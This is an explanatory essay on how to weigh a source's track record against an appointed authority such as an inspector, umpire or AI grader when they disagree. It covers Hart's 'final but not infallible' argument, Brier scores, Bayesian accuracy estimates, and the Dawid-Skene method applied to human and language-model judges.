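# How to Weigh a Source's Track Record Against Its Designated Authority When Sources Conflict

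## What it means for a reliable source and an appointed authority to conflict

Institutions appoint people, offices and machines to answer questions such as whether a part is sound, a runner is out, or an exam answer is correct. A conflict arises when the appointee gives one answer and somebody with no appointment, but a better record of being right on such questions, gives another. Philosophers of law and sport have debated these conflicts for decades, and psychologists study how children and adults handle them. They have also become a practical problem in building AI systems, where an automatic marker sometimes marks a right answer wrong.

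A hypothetical factory makes metal brackets for aircraft seats and has appointed an inspector to pass or reject each one. A technician on the same line has no say over inspection, but she checks brackets with a hand lens and keeps notes. Over the past year the two disagreed about forty brackets. A laboratory later cut all forty open and found that the technician had been right about thirty-one. Today the inspector passes a bracket that the technician says is cracked.

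The inspector is a *designated authority*, which is a person, office or system appointed to give the answer on a question, however accurate the answers are. The laboratory's results are part of each source's *track record*, meaning its past answers checked against something other than the source itself. If the factory had instead scored both of them by agreement with the inspector, the technician would have got none of the forty right and the inspector would have got them all, and the factory would have learned nothing about cracks from the scores. The technician is a *reliable non-authority* because she has a good track record but was not appointed to give the answer.

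"Authority" also covers two things that come apart here. An *epistemic authority* is a source that someone has reason to think more likely to be right than they are themselves. A shift manager who cannot tell a crack from a scratch has reason to see the technician that way. *Practical authority* is the right to decide what happens, and it can hold even when the decision is a mistake. The inspector has that over the release of brackets. (How far either sort should displace a person's own reasons is the subject of Joseph Raz's and Linda Zagzebski's accounts of authority.)

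In AI development, a *grader* has the inspector's role. A grader is anything that assigns labels such as "correct", "incorrect" or "preferred" to an AI system's answers. It can be an answer key, a test program, a person or another model. It has authority because developers use its labels, right or wrong, to train or evaluate the system.

A *reward model* is a grader that developers train on human or AI preferences, often pairs of answers with the better one marked, until it can score answers nobody has judged. They then use its scores to train another model. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the other model can learn to produce more of it.

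### What the appointee's job is

Before anyone compares records, it helps to establish whether the inspector's "pass" is meant to report a fact, settle a question officially, or create a new status. A doctor who diagnoses a broken wrist is reporting a fact that existed before she spoke, so a better X-ray can show that she was wrong and change the diagnosis. A referee's call is also about something that already happened, but it has *finality*, meaning that it stands for official purposes whether or not it is correct. When a minister with the power to appoint judges signs a letter of appointment, her signature makes the person a judge. An outsider who is good at predicting appointments could correct her only on whether she had the power to sign and whether she chose well.

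In an old joke, three baseball umpires disagree about what their job is. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. *Comedy and Philosophy* quotes the joke from a 1954 textbook and connects it with the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a performative utterance, one that changes something by being spoken.

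Even on a plain fact, an official's verdict may not express what the official believes. *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence* (Lenta and Beck, 2006) explains that in cricket, an umpire may give a batsman out only if the fielding side appeals and the umpire is certain. A batsman who is out in fact can therefore properly be "Not out" officially because nobody appealed.

They also discuss a stranger case from the philosopher Colin Radford. The ball hits the batsman's leg on its way to the stumps, and a fielder catches it before it lands. The batsman is out caught if the ball brushed his bat first, and out "leg before wicket" if it didn't. The umpire is sure that one of these happened but can't tell which. The laws require him to name the ground for dismissal and be certain of it, so he must say "Not out" about a batsman he knows to be out.

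If the company told its inspector to reject only brackets he was certain were cracked, then "pass" means "not certainly cracked", and he may have made some of his thirty-one apparent errors by following instructions despite his doubts. The company would still have shipped cracked brackets, but those errors would reflect its threshold more than his eyesight.

### Hart on finality and infallibility

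*Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), is the classic treatment of rulings that are final and can still be wrong. Hart was answering sceptics who held that the law is simply whatever the courts say it is. The sceptics had some reason for this view. Once a supreme court has ruled, saying that it ruled wrongly changes nobody's rights, so it can look pedantic to distinguish "final" from "infallible".

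Hart's reply starts from a game in which the players keep their own score. Each applies the scoring rule to what just happened, and mostly they agree. Then they bring in an official scorer whose rulings are final. A player's own count now has no effect on the result, and in that sense the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule is the same as before, and the scorer's duty is to apply it as best he can. A player who complains that the last run should have counted is still applying the rule, only unofficially. Hart thinks it would be absurd to treat the complaint as a false prediction of the scorer's ruling.

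Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", where the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses. Players in that game could only predict the scorer's rulings, and the scorer could never be wrong because there would be nothing for him to get right. Cricket and baseball differ from this game because their scoring rules, though vague at the edges (Hart's term is "open texture"), have a core of settled meaning that the scorer is not free to depart from. This core gives players and scorer a common standard, which is why Hart can say that the scorer's rulings are final but not infallible.

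Hart acknowledges that a scorer may make honest mistakes, be drunk, or cheat, and record a run when the batsman never moved. A higher body can hear appeals, but they have to stop with someone, who is also fallible. Hart says a game can survive isolated wrong rulings, though he doesn't specify how many. If they become frequent, or the scorer abandons the scoring rule, either the players stop accepting his rulings or they are playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion".

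Courts are harder to classify because the law has no answer to some questions until a court rules, and the ruling then makes the law. A single judgment can find facts, apply a clear statute and settle an open point of law, so whether the court's job is to find an existing answer or create one can vary from issue to issue.

Hart's contrast determines whether the technician and the inspector conflict over the bracket at all. "Defective" means something more like "cracked beyond the tolerance in the specification", so the two of them are answering the same question and the laboratory can find out which of them was right. If it meant "rejected by the inspector", the technician could at best be good at predicting the inspector's decision.

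The same conflict arose in a real game in March 2024, when Manasquan High, a New Jersey school, lost a state basketball semifinal to Camden by 46–45 after the referees ruled that a Manasquan shot at the buzzer had come too late. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the officials later watched the video and concluded that the shot should have counted. The state athletic association apologised but let the result stand, because its rules don't allow anyone to change the score once an official has left the court. The referees' ruling was final but still mistaken, which would have been impossible under scorer's discretion, where a shot counts whenever the official says it does.

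People use the word "discretion" for quite different powers, which causes trouble in these arguments. In *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, Shiner (2011) reviews three senses that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished: a decision may require judgment, no other official may be able to reverse it, or it may not be bound by any standard set by the relevant authority. Only the third sense comes close to Hart's imaginary game, and Shiner notes that even there Dworkin required the decision to be rational and fair.

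Baseball's official scorer decides such things as whether a batter earned a hit or a fielder made an error, and the rule for scorers uses "discretion" in a milder sense. In the text given by Baseball Rules Academy's *9.01 Official Scorer (General Rules)*, the scorer makes a preliminary call before the next batter's turn, then confirms or revises it "at his or her discretion" within 24 hours of the game. Clubs and players may not protest to the scorer. The time allowed for revision suggests that there is a right answer for the scorer to reach.

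### When the standard itself takes interpretation

Hart's argument depends on the settled core of the rule. Tallarita (2026), in *Calling Balls and Strikes*, an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that this core is less settled than it looks, using the example that seems most mechanical, calling pitches in baseball. If a batter does not swing, the pitch is a strike when any part of the ball passes through the strike zone above home plate, and otherwise it is a ball. US Chief Justice John Roberts compared judging to umpiring on the assumption that an umpire merely reports what is there.

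Tallarita takes some of his evidence from the rulebook, which defines the strike zone as a space over the plate but illustrates it with a flat rectangle. A pitch that curves round the front and clips the back corner is therefore a strike by the definition but a ball by the picture. Most of his evidence comes from how umpires call the zone in practice. In the 1970s the top of the zone sank from the armpits to somewhere between the armpits and the waist, though the written rules didn't change. Umpires also enlarge the zone to speed up a slow game. In children's leagues they adjust it to how well the children play, although the official definition there is almost the same as the professionals'.

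Tallarita argues that an umpire's calls can be right or wrong. The standard is the written rules together with shared practices and unwritten principles about how people ought to play the game. He disagrees with the umpire who thinks that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

Tallarita's main example is the end of a 1956 World Series game. Umpire Babe Pinelli called a third strike on Dale Mitchell, completing a perfect game (no opposing batter reaches base) for the pitcher, Don Larsen. The biologist and baseball fan Stephen Jay Gould thought that the pitch was outside the zone but the call was still right, because with so much at stake a batter has to swing at anything close. Mitchell Berman, a legal philosopher, objected in correspondence that this confuses prudence with the norms of the game. The batter took a risk by not swinging, but it doesn't follow that his not swinging counts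 in favour of the call. Tallarita replies that he claims only that people may legitimately argue about whether such an unwritten rule exists. This is much weaker than saying that Pinelli was right, and Berman's objection seems sound against the stronger claim.

This calls into question the standard for identifying bad calls, but it doesn't overturn Hart, because "final and not infallible" requires only that bad calls occur. Major League Baseball grades its umpires with automated ball-tracking and counts calls that disagree with the computed zone as incorrect, apart from a small margin. (The challenge system that the league planned for 2026 uses the technology during games as well.) If Tallarita is right, the tracker has an excellent record on where the ball went and a less certain one on whether the pitch was a strike. Similarly, the laboratory can measure a crack in the bracket to a hundredth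 of a millimetre, but whether a crack of that length makes the bracket defective depends on the specification and how the trade interprets it.

One of his examples is ambiguous. The league's latest agreement with the umpires cut the margin of error allowed in grading their calls from two inches to three-quarters of an inch, and in 2025 players noticed that the strike zone had shrunk. Umpires who change their calls when the grading changes may be reinterpreting the game, or they may just be protecting their grades.

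In *Why Jim Joyce Wasn't Wrong*, Griffioen (2015) goes further towards the view that a runner is safe or out because the umpire says so. In 2010, the umpire Jim Joyce called a runner safe with two outs in the ninth inning, which ended Armando Galarraga's bid for a perfect game, and commentators described the call as a mistake. Griffioen objects that people who call it a mistake assume that whether a runner is safe or out doesn't depend on the umpire. She compares the question to the dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro*, whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy or it is holy because they love it, and defends a view she calls "restricted umpire voluntarism".

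An essay carried by NHPR, a public radio broadcaster, raises the obvious difficulty: everyone recognises bad calls and argues over them, which makes good sense if the facts are independent of the umpire. For practical purposes, it may be enough to separate two questions. The first is whether the throw beat the runner to the base, which does not depend on any umpire, so camera footage can be weighed against his call. The second is whether the runner is officially "safe", which may well depend on the umpire's call, and a camera has no authority to decide that.

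### What to believe, what to do, what to record

The shift manager with the disputed bracket has three decisions to make, and they can have different answers.

The manager should judge whether the bracket is cracked by the evidence, and job titles count only as part of that evidence. The technician was right in about three-quarters of the forty past disagreements. Unless something sets this bracket apart from those cases, the manager should think it more likely cracked than not.

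What to do also depends on the stakes. A seat coming loose in an aircraft is far worse than having to repeat a test, so it could be sensible to hold the bracket even if the chance of a crack is only one in twenty. If the bracket were for a garden chair, it might be sensible to ship it even at one in three. The decision also depends on who has the right to make it. If the company gave release decisions to the inspector, the technician may not scrap the bracket on her own, however good her record. She can ask for a second test or go to someone with the power to overrule him.

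Lenta and Beck argue that who makes a decision can matter even when the decision is right. They use an example from the political philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in which British politicians cannot settle a dispute about the electoral system, so the queen loses patience and decrees an answer that happens to be right. Citizens could still complain that she took a decision that belonged to them. Lenta and Beck count this sort of consideration, together with efficiency, as a good reason for holding umpires to the rules, though not necessarily an overriding one. Similarly, if anyone in a factory who feels sure can scrap parts, nobody knows who is responsible for the parts that were shipped.

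Recording the verdict is separate from deciding what to believe or do. The inspection log has a column for the inspector's verdict, and the correct entry is "passed" because he passed the bracket. If the manager writes "rejected" because the technician seems more trustworthy, the log misstates the inspector's verdict and any later count of his errors will be unreliable. The technician's finding belongs in a separate entry under her name. The manager can therefore consistently believe that the bracket is cracked, hold it back for a test, and log it as passed.

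Private records kept alongside the official one do no harm as long as everyone can tell them apart. Many baseball fans keep their own scorecards. An essay in Defector urges them to stop deferring to the official scorer, but it also describes the etiquette of waiting for the official ruling before marking a doubtful play. A fan who writes "error" where the scorer ruled "single" doesn't change the league's statistics.

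A column heading causes harm when it doesn't make clear whether the entries are findings or opinions. Under "defective?", one clerk may enter laboratory findings and another the inspector's opinions, and a reader who mistakes the opinions for findings will accept any errors the inspector made. Datasets for AI systems can cause the same confusion when "correct" means only that a grader marked the answer correct.

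### Why an appointment is usually evidence, and when it is not

Even before anyone has counted results, the manager can treat the inspector's title as some evidence of reliability. Employers usually try to avoid careless candidates, and they train the people they choose, who then learn more on the job. Pinelli, by Tallarita's account, had officiated almost a thousand games over twenty-two years, and his reactions rested on tens of thousands of earlier calls. Appointees also often have to answer for their errors, as baseball's umpires do when the tracking system checks their calls, so they have a reason to take care.

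They may also have better access to the evidence. The inspector might have an X-ray of today's bracket that the technician has never seen. For the same reason, the laws of cricket require an umpire in doubt to consult his colleague on any point the colleague may have been better placed to see.

Access to evidence deserves separate attention because it can change from one case to the next. The inspector's results on the forty brackets already reflect whatever selection, training and accountability did for his accuracy, so giving him extra credit for those would count them twice. But if he had an X-ray today and lacked one on those forty occasions, his record doesn't reflect that advantage, so the manager would do well to ask him what he looked at.

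Any of these supports can be missing. Lenta and Beck observed that in 2006 no rule required cricket umpires to have training or experience beyond knowing the laws of the game. Some companies fill posts by seniority, rota or family connection. Institutions also appoint people for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as ending arguments quickly or keeping a decision with someone answerable to voters. At the extreme, a coin toss has final authority over which cricket side chooses whether to bat first, but it has no accuracy.

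Accountability can even make an inspector less accurate, if his bonus depends on how many brackets ship. His "pass" is evidence that a bracket is sound only to the extent that he is more likely to pass sound brackets than cracked ones, so if he passes everything, the manager learns nothing from today's verdict.

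## Measuring a source's track record

To find out how often the inspector is right, someone has to go through past verdicts and count, because the shift manager can't judge this from a job title. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which verdicts to count and what to compare them with.

The manager should first choose past brackets similar to today's in kind and difficulty, because a manager who chose them after seeing the scores could make either source look better. The manager should then find a way to check the verdicts that is independent of both sources, score both sources, and estimate how uncertain the scores are.

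*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) recommends testing experts on the kinds of question they will have to answer for the decision at hand. It suggests taking the questions from unpublished results, old case studies or data from other places, where an answer exists but the experts probably don't know it. In the factory, this means picking brackets of the same type at random from last year's production and sending them to the laboratory, whether or not anyone disputed them.

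The forty disputed brackets show that the technician was usually right when the two disagreed, which is what the manager most wants to know today. They don't show how accurate either person is overall, because both may have missed the same cracks in brackets they agreed about. Few workplaces have forty resolved disagreements on file, so a manager will usually have to start from a separate record for each person.

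The labels used to check a source can also be wrong. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) scored seven language models as judges on 250 benchmark items, treating the published human labels as correct. Some of the items the models disagreed about most had published labels that were hard either to defend or to reject. By the paper's own account, where the true label is uncertain, some of what it counted as model error would be better counted as labelling error.

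### Accuracy, calibration and the Brier score

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that were right. At a second hypothetical plant, an inspector judged 200 brackets that a laboratory later cut open, and he was right about 164, or 82%. But if 36 of the 200 were cracked, someone who passed every bracket without looking would have had the same accuracy.

It therefore helps to count missed cracks and false alarms separately. Suppose the inspector caught 18 of the 36 cracked brackets and passed 146 of the 164 sound ones. His "pass" would then be right 89% of the time and his "reject" only half the time. Both figures also depend on how common cracks are. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), a review of the same problem in medicine, points out that the chance that a positive result is correct varies with how common the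 disease is, even if the test's error rates stay the same.

Some sources give probabilities instead of verdicts. A source is *calibrated* if, among the brackets it rates 80% likely to be cracked, about 80% are cracked. The *Brier score* measures how close the probabilities come to the outcomes. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for cracked, 0 for sound). Lower scores are better, and a source that always gives 50% scores 0.25.

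| Bracket | Cracked? | Technician | Inspector | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90% | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | yes | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| 3 | no | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| 4 | no | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| 5 | no | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Brier score | | 0.092 | 0.200 | 0.240 |

The technician and the inspector are equally accurate, since each was right about four of the five brackets. The technician has a better Brier score because she was doubtful about the bracket she got wrong, while the inspector was certain. The clerk is perfectly calibrated on this set because two of the five brackets were cracked, but he doesn't help identify which ones, so calibration alone is a poor reason to trust a source.

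Squaring the difference gives people a reason to be honest. If someone believes a crack has probability *p* and reports *q*, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Without squaring, a person who believed 60% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.40 for reporting 100%.

### What twenty cases can show

The second plant also has a checker, who has no say over which brackets ship. She judged 20 randomly drawn brackets of the same type, and the laboratory found she was right about 19. Her 95% looks much better than the inspector's 82%, but it is based on a tenth as many cases.

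One way to allow for this is to treat each person's true accuracy as an unknown number between 0 and 1. A *uniform prior* means starting with every value equally plausible. After *s* right answers in *n* cases, the plausibility of an accuracy *a* is proportional to *a*^*s* × (1 − *a*)^(*n* − *s*), which is a Beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *n* − *s* + 1. Its average is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 165/202 for the inspector and 20/22 for the checker. The 95% interval is the range left after cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end.

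| Record | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval | Probability of being better than the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector, 164 of 200 | 0.82 | 0.76 to 0.87 | |
| Checker, 19 of 20 | 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Checker, if 4 of 5 | 0.71 | 0.36 to 0.96 | 0.30 |

The last column shows how often the checker's accuracy is higher when an accuracy is drawn at random from each person's distribution many times. An exact calculation gives the same figures. With 19 of 20, she is probably better, though there is about one chance in eleven that she isn't. The two intervals overlap almost completely, which shows why overlap is a bad test of whether two sources differ. Her estimated accuracy and the probability that she is better are both 0.91 by coincidence.

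With 4 of 5 correct, the checker's raw score is 80%, almost level with the inspector's, but the estimate drops to 0.71 because five cases do little to shift the starting assumption. The manager can choose a different assumption. Knowing that people with the checker's training usually get about 80% right, the manager might give that knowledge the weight of ten earlier cases, eight of them correct. The estimate from 4 of 5 would then be 12/15, or 0.80, while the estimate from 19 of 20 would hardly change, from 0.91 to 0.90. When a record is as short as five cases, the estimate mostly reflects the manager's starting assumption.

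These intervals also assume that the cases are independent. Twenty brackets from one bad casting, all cracked in the same place, are closer to one test than to twenty. In every setting that *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* examined, a language model's repeated verdicts on the same item were too strongly correlated for the usual independent-trials formula to apply.

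### What corrupts a record

Judging mostly easy cases is the most innocent way for a source to get a misleading record. Suppose half of the inspector's 200 brackets were obvious and half were difficult, and he got 98 of the obvious ones and 66 of the difficult ones right. Suppose also that 18 of the checker's 20 brackets were obvious, and her one mistake was on one of the two difficult ones. Her score of 19 out of 20 is then almost no evidence of how well she judges difficult brackets, which are the ones people argue about. It would be fairer to compare the two on brackets of similar difficulty, and better still to compare them on the same brackets.

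Cherry-picking does more damage because the missing cases leave no trace. The checker might write down her suspicions only after the laboratory confirms them, or decline to judge anything doubtful. The manager can prevent this by asking for verdicts in advance on a fixed list of brackets, with "don't know" recorded as an answer. Choosing the *source* after seeing the results causes a similar problem. If a thousand people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about one of them should get a perfect record by chance.

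A track record can also be out of date or come from a different kind of problem. If the factory changes from aluminium to a composite, experience of spotting cracks in metal may be much less useful. Burgman and colleagues cite research in which experts do badly when they have to adapt to new situations or get little feedback. They contrast these experts with weather forecasters, who find out within days whether they were right.

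Copied answers are harder to spot. If the checker looks at the inspector's verdict before giving her own and follows it, her answers will be as accurate as his. Her record will correctly show that accuracy, but it covers only cases where she followed him, so we can't use it to judge how reliable she is when she disagrees with him.

Copying also makes agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a guru with slavish followers and shows that counting the followers adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. A listener should weigh one person's opinion by the ratio of how likely that person is to hold it if it is true to how likely if it is false. When a second person agrees, the listener multiplies that ratio by a second ratio, which is how likely the second person was to agree with the first if the opinion is true, divided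 by how likely if it is false. A blind follower agrees either way, so the second ratio is 1. It is also 1 for someone who follows 80% of the time regardless of the truth. If someone instead agrees 80% of the time when the first person is right and only 40% when he is wrong, the second ratio is 2, and the agreement is further evidence for the opinion.

### When the authority keeps the record

A record with these faults still has some connection to the truth, but the connection is much weaker if you score people by how often they agree with the authority, as the first factory might have done with its forty brackets.

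Suppose the second plant's inspector is right 82% of the time and the checker 91%, and their mistakes are independent. They agree about 76% of the time, either because both are right (0.82 × 0.91, or about 0.746) or because both are wrong (0.18 × 0.09, or about 0.016). If the plant scores both against the inspector's log, the checker gets 76% and the inspector gets 100%. A flawless checker would get 82%. The only way to score 100% is to give the inspector's verdict every time, so a plant that promoted people on this score would end up promoting those who copy the inspector.

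Walter and Irwig describe how medical researchers are tempted to assume that a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis. If researchers treat a fallible clinician or test as error-free, they will overestimate the error rates of the other clinicians or tests they compare with it.

The authority can bias the record by deciding which cases get checked, even if it doesn't judge whether any answers are correct. If the laboratory receives only brackets the inspector rejected, it will find his false alarms but never the cracked brackets he passed. In medicine, patients often get a second test only if the first was abnormal. Walter and Irwig accept that this practice may suit routine care but consider it generally inadequate for measuring the tests' accuracy.

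An "upheld on appeal" rate has the same weakness if the inspector's own office hears the appeals. Before using any record, the manager should ask who decided which answers were right and who chose the cases.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate how often each observer errs from the observers' answers alone, when there is no laboratory result to check them against. Dawid and Skene had medical records in mind, and one of their examples was five anaesthetists rating patients' fitness for surgery. The method relies on the fact that when observers make mistakes independently, more accurate observers agree with each other more often.

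In this example, three sources, A, B and C, each judge the same 20 brackets. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that half the brackets are cracked and that each source is as likely to miss a crack as to report one that isn't there. The last three columns give the estimated probability that the majority verdict is right.

| Verdicts | Brackets | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
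| All three agree | 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A alone dissents | 2 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| B alone dissents | 3 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| C alone dissents | 5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

1. Treat the majority verdict as provisionally correct. A is then wrong on 2 brackets out of 20, B on 3 and C on 5, which gives error rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25.
2. Use these rates to work out how likely each majority verdict is to be right. Where A dissents alone, B and C could be right and A wrong (0.85 × 0.75 × 0.10, or about 0.064), or the reverse (0.90 × 0.15 × 0.25, or about 0.034). The majority is therefore right with probability 0.064/(0.064 + 0.034), or about 0.65.
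3. Estimate the error rates again, counting fractions of errors. Each of A's lone dissents now counts as 0.65 of an error, and A also takes a small share of the blame for majorities that may be wrong. The new rates are 0.11 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.30 for C.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the sixth round, the estimate for the two brackets where A alone dissents falls below one half, so A becomes more likely to be right on them than B and C together. The error rates settle at about 0.07 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.33 for C. A comes out best because it agrees with B on 15 brackets and with C on 13, while B and C agree on only 12. Twenty brackets are far too few to rely on this in practice. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and even this table takes several rounds.

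The full model drops both simplifications by estimating how common each true category is and giving each source separate error rates for each category. *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide for users of the statistics program Stan, gives the equation for step 2. The probability that an item belongs to a category is proportional to how common the category is, multiplied by each source's chance of giving the answer it gave if that category were the true one.

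The full model needs at least three sources, as Walter and Irwig show by counting unknowns. With two sources and yes-or-no answers, the model has five unknowns (two error rates for each source and the frequency of the condition), but the data supply only three independent numbers. With three sources, there are seven of each. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two language-model classifiers, so it had to bring in outside information, and it set the starting values from 400 human-assigned labels.

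Walter and Irwig also apply the model to three radiologists who looked for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The model estimated that the radiologists missed 24%, 36% and 25% of real cases. Taking the majority opinion as true would have given only 15%, 25% and 16%. But the model's estimates had standard errors of between 11 and 17 percentage points because, despite the large sample, there were few real cases to miss. The model estimated that only about 5% of the men had the condition.

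The second radiologist looks worst. Walter and Irwig say he may be less accurate or using different criteria, but that the figures would also fit if the first and third readers shared errors. Shared errors are the method's main weakness. Suppose B and C always give the same verdict and are wrong on 20 brackets out of 100, while A is wrong on only 10. If all three are wrong on 2 of the same brackets, A disagrees with the others 26 times. The algorithm will estimate that B and C never err and that A is wrong 26% of the time. The most accurate source gets the worst score because it is the independent one, and more data of the same kind would only make the wrong estimates look more certain.

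Language models used as judges tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and scored them against the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

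Dawid and Skene's algorithm could not fix this. On Kohli's main dataset, it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. It did slightly better than the majority (89.5% versus 88.7%) on another dataset, where the task was to choose the more likely explanation of some events. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the newest, and later ones might share fewer errors. But using models from different companies didn't help much here, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from two companies.

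Hard cases can lead sources to make the same errors even when they have had no contact with each other. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that the model has no term for an item's difficulty, and describes an alternative, GLAD, that includes one but gives each source only a single ability score. Difficulty seems to have mattered little for Kohli's panel, though. It explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy on the main dataset and what independent judges would have achieved.

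The model would also fit the data just as well if every inferred "cracked" and "sound" were swapped and every accurate source were treated as inaccurate, and vice versa. Users have to choose between the two versions. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) chooses the one that agrees with the majority, which assumes that the majority is usually right.

With four or more sources, the data contain enough spare information to test for shared errors, but Walter and Irwig warn that the test may miss them. Even a few dozen independently checked cases are a better safeguard. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) applies this approach to language-model judges and examines how best to use a limited number of checked labels.

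### How well status predicts accuracy

A manager who has no usable track record for a source may fall back on reputation. Burgman and colleagues tested how well reputation predicts performance at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010, with 123 experts in medicine, epidemiology, ecology and related fields. The participants introduced themselves, in some workshops for only about a minute each, and then privately rated how well they expected each person, including themselves, to do on a scale from 0 to 10. An expert's status was the average rating from the others.

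The experts then answered five to ten factual questions from their field. For each, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They discussed the answers and then made a second estimate privately. The researchers scored the best guesses by their distance from the truth, rescaling the distances so that one very inaccurate answer could not dominate the score.

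People agreed closely about who the experts were. Self-ratings and ratings from others correlated at 0.68 to 0.94 across the workshops, and status generally rose with years of experience. The link between status and performance was much weaker. Correlations between status and error ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it, with negative values meaning that higher-status experts did better. None was statistically significant.

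Burgman and colleagues conclude that status cannot identify the accurate people and that only testing can. This somewhat overstates their results, which are good evidence that status is a weak guide but can't show that it is no guide at all. Nine of the twelve correlations point towards higher-status experts doing better, and their average, weighted by workshop size, is roughly −0.2 both before and after discussion. Groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to detect an effect of that size reliably, and scores based on five to ten questions are noisy, which pushes correlations towards zero.

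The study also tested a narrow range of status. Every participant was a professional with relevant training, so the results are little evidence of how experts compare with laypeople, whom experts generally outperform in their own field. The paper uses "track record" to mean things like a list of publications when it calls an expert's track record a poor guide. The researchers recommend using a count of checked answers instead.

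Their most practical finding may be that the group's average after discussion generally did at least as well as its most highly regarded member, though in one workshop that member did slightly better. They also mention proposals to weight experts by their test scores, which is one way to combine sources once their records are known.

*Ditch the 'Experts'* (Colvin, 2006), a *Fortune* column about the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book on expert political judgment, reported that more famous forecasters were less accurate. Fame differs from the esteem of colleagues, and pundits may become famous for being bold. Kohli's judges show a small, more recent parallel. On the main dataset, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was the most accurate, and the better-known GPT-4o was second to last. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on another dataset, so a ranking from one task may not carry over to the next.

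### How a novice can check an expert

Testing people requires somebody who can tell a right answer from a wrong one, and a novice often can't. Goldman's *Experts* is about how a listener who knows too little to judge a question can choose between two experts who disagree on it. It lists five kinds of evidence the listener might use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, credentials and other appraisals of the experts, signs of bias or self-interest, and past track records.

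Goldman has reservations about most of the ways a novice can judge between experts. A novice can rarely assess the premises of a technical argument. If one expert keeps answering the other's objections while her own go unanswered, that is some sign of greater expertise, but a polished debater can give the same impression. Counting the experts who agree is misleading when they copy each other. Credentials come from other experts, so the novice has to decide whether to trust those experts too. Self-interest is often easier to discover. Goldman cites a review of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

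Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, but the novice would seem to need expertise to know that an expert was right about past questions.

His answer is that a novice may be unable to check a claim at one time but able to check it easily at another. He imagines someone predicting in 2000 that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 can only guess whether she is right, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can check by looking up. If her predictions of this kind keep coming true, onlookers can infer that she has some way of knowing that they lack, without learning any astronomy.

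Repairs work the same way. A car owner who doesn't know why the engine won't start can still see that it starts after the mechanic replaces a part. Goldman adds that many of these questions have a huge number of possible answers. A doctor choosing among thousands of medicines is unlikely to keep picking the right one by luck, so a few such successes can be stronger evidence than a long run of correct yes-or-no answers.

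Once novices have verified a few experts, they can place some trust in the people those experts trained or vouch for. A credential can become evidence of expertise in this way, though Goldman notes that some experts are better than others at passing on what they know.

The argument works best where results arrive soon and are easy to observe. An economist may have an excellent record of forecasting next quarter's inflation and still be a poor guide to the effects of a policy over thirty years. The claims that can be checked may be a biased sample of what she says. Goldman offers no general procedure and says that a novice will only occasionally be able to find out the records of the experts in a dispute. A juror, for example, can't look up how often two conflicting expert witnesses have each been right.

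## Combining record and authority into one estimate

At the second plant, the inspector has passed a bracket that the checker says is cracked. From their records, adjusted for small numbers as before, we estimate the inspector's accuracy at 0.817 and the checker's at 0.909. The manager wants to know how likely the bracket is to be cracked, given that they disagree.

When the checker and the inspector disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose for now that there was a 50% chance of a crack before anyone looked, and that their errors are independent. The chance that she is right and he is wrong is 0.909 × 0.183, or about 0.166. The chance of the reverse is 0.817 × 0.091, or about 0.074. She is therefore right in 0.166/(0.166 + 0.074) of their conflicts, or about 69%. This is well below her overall accuracy of 90.9%, because the inspector's disagreement is evidence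 that she is wrong.

### The log-odds rule

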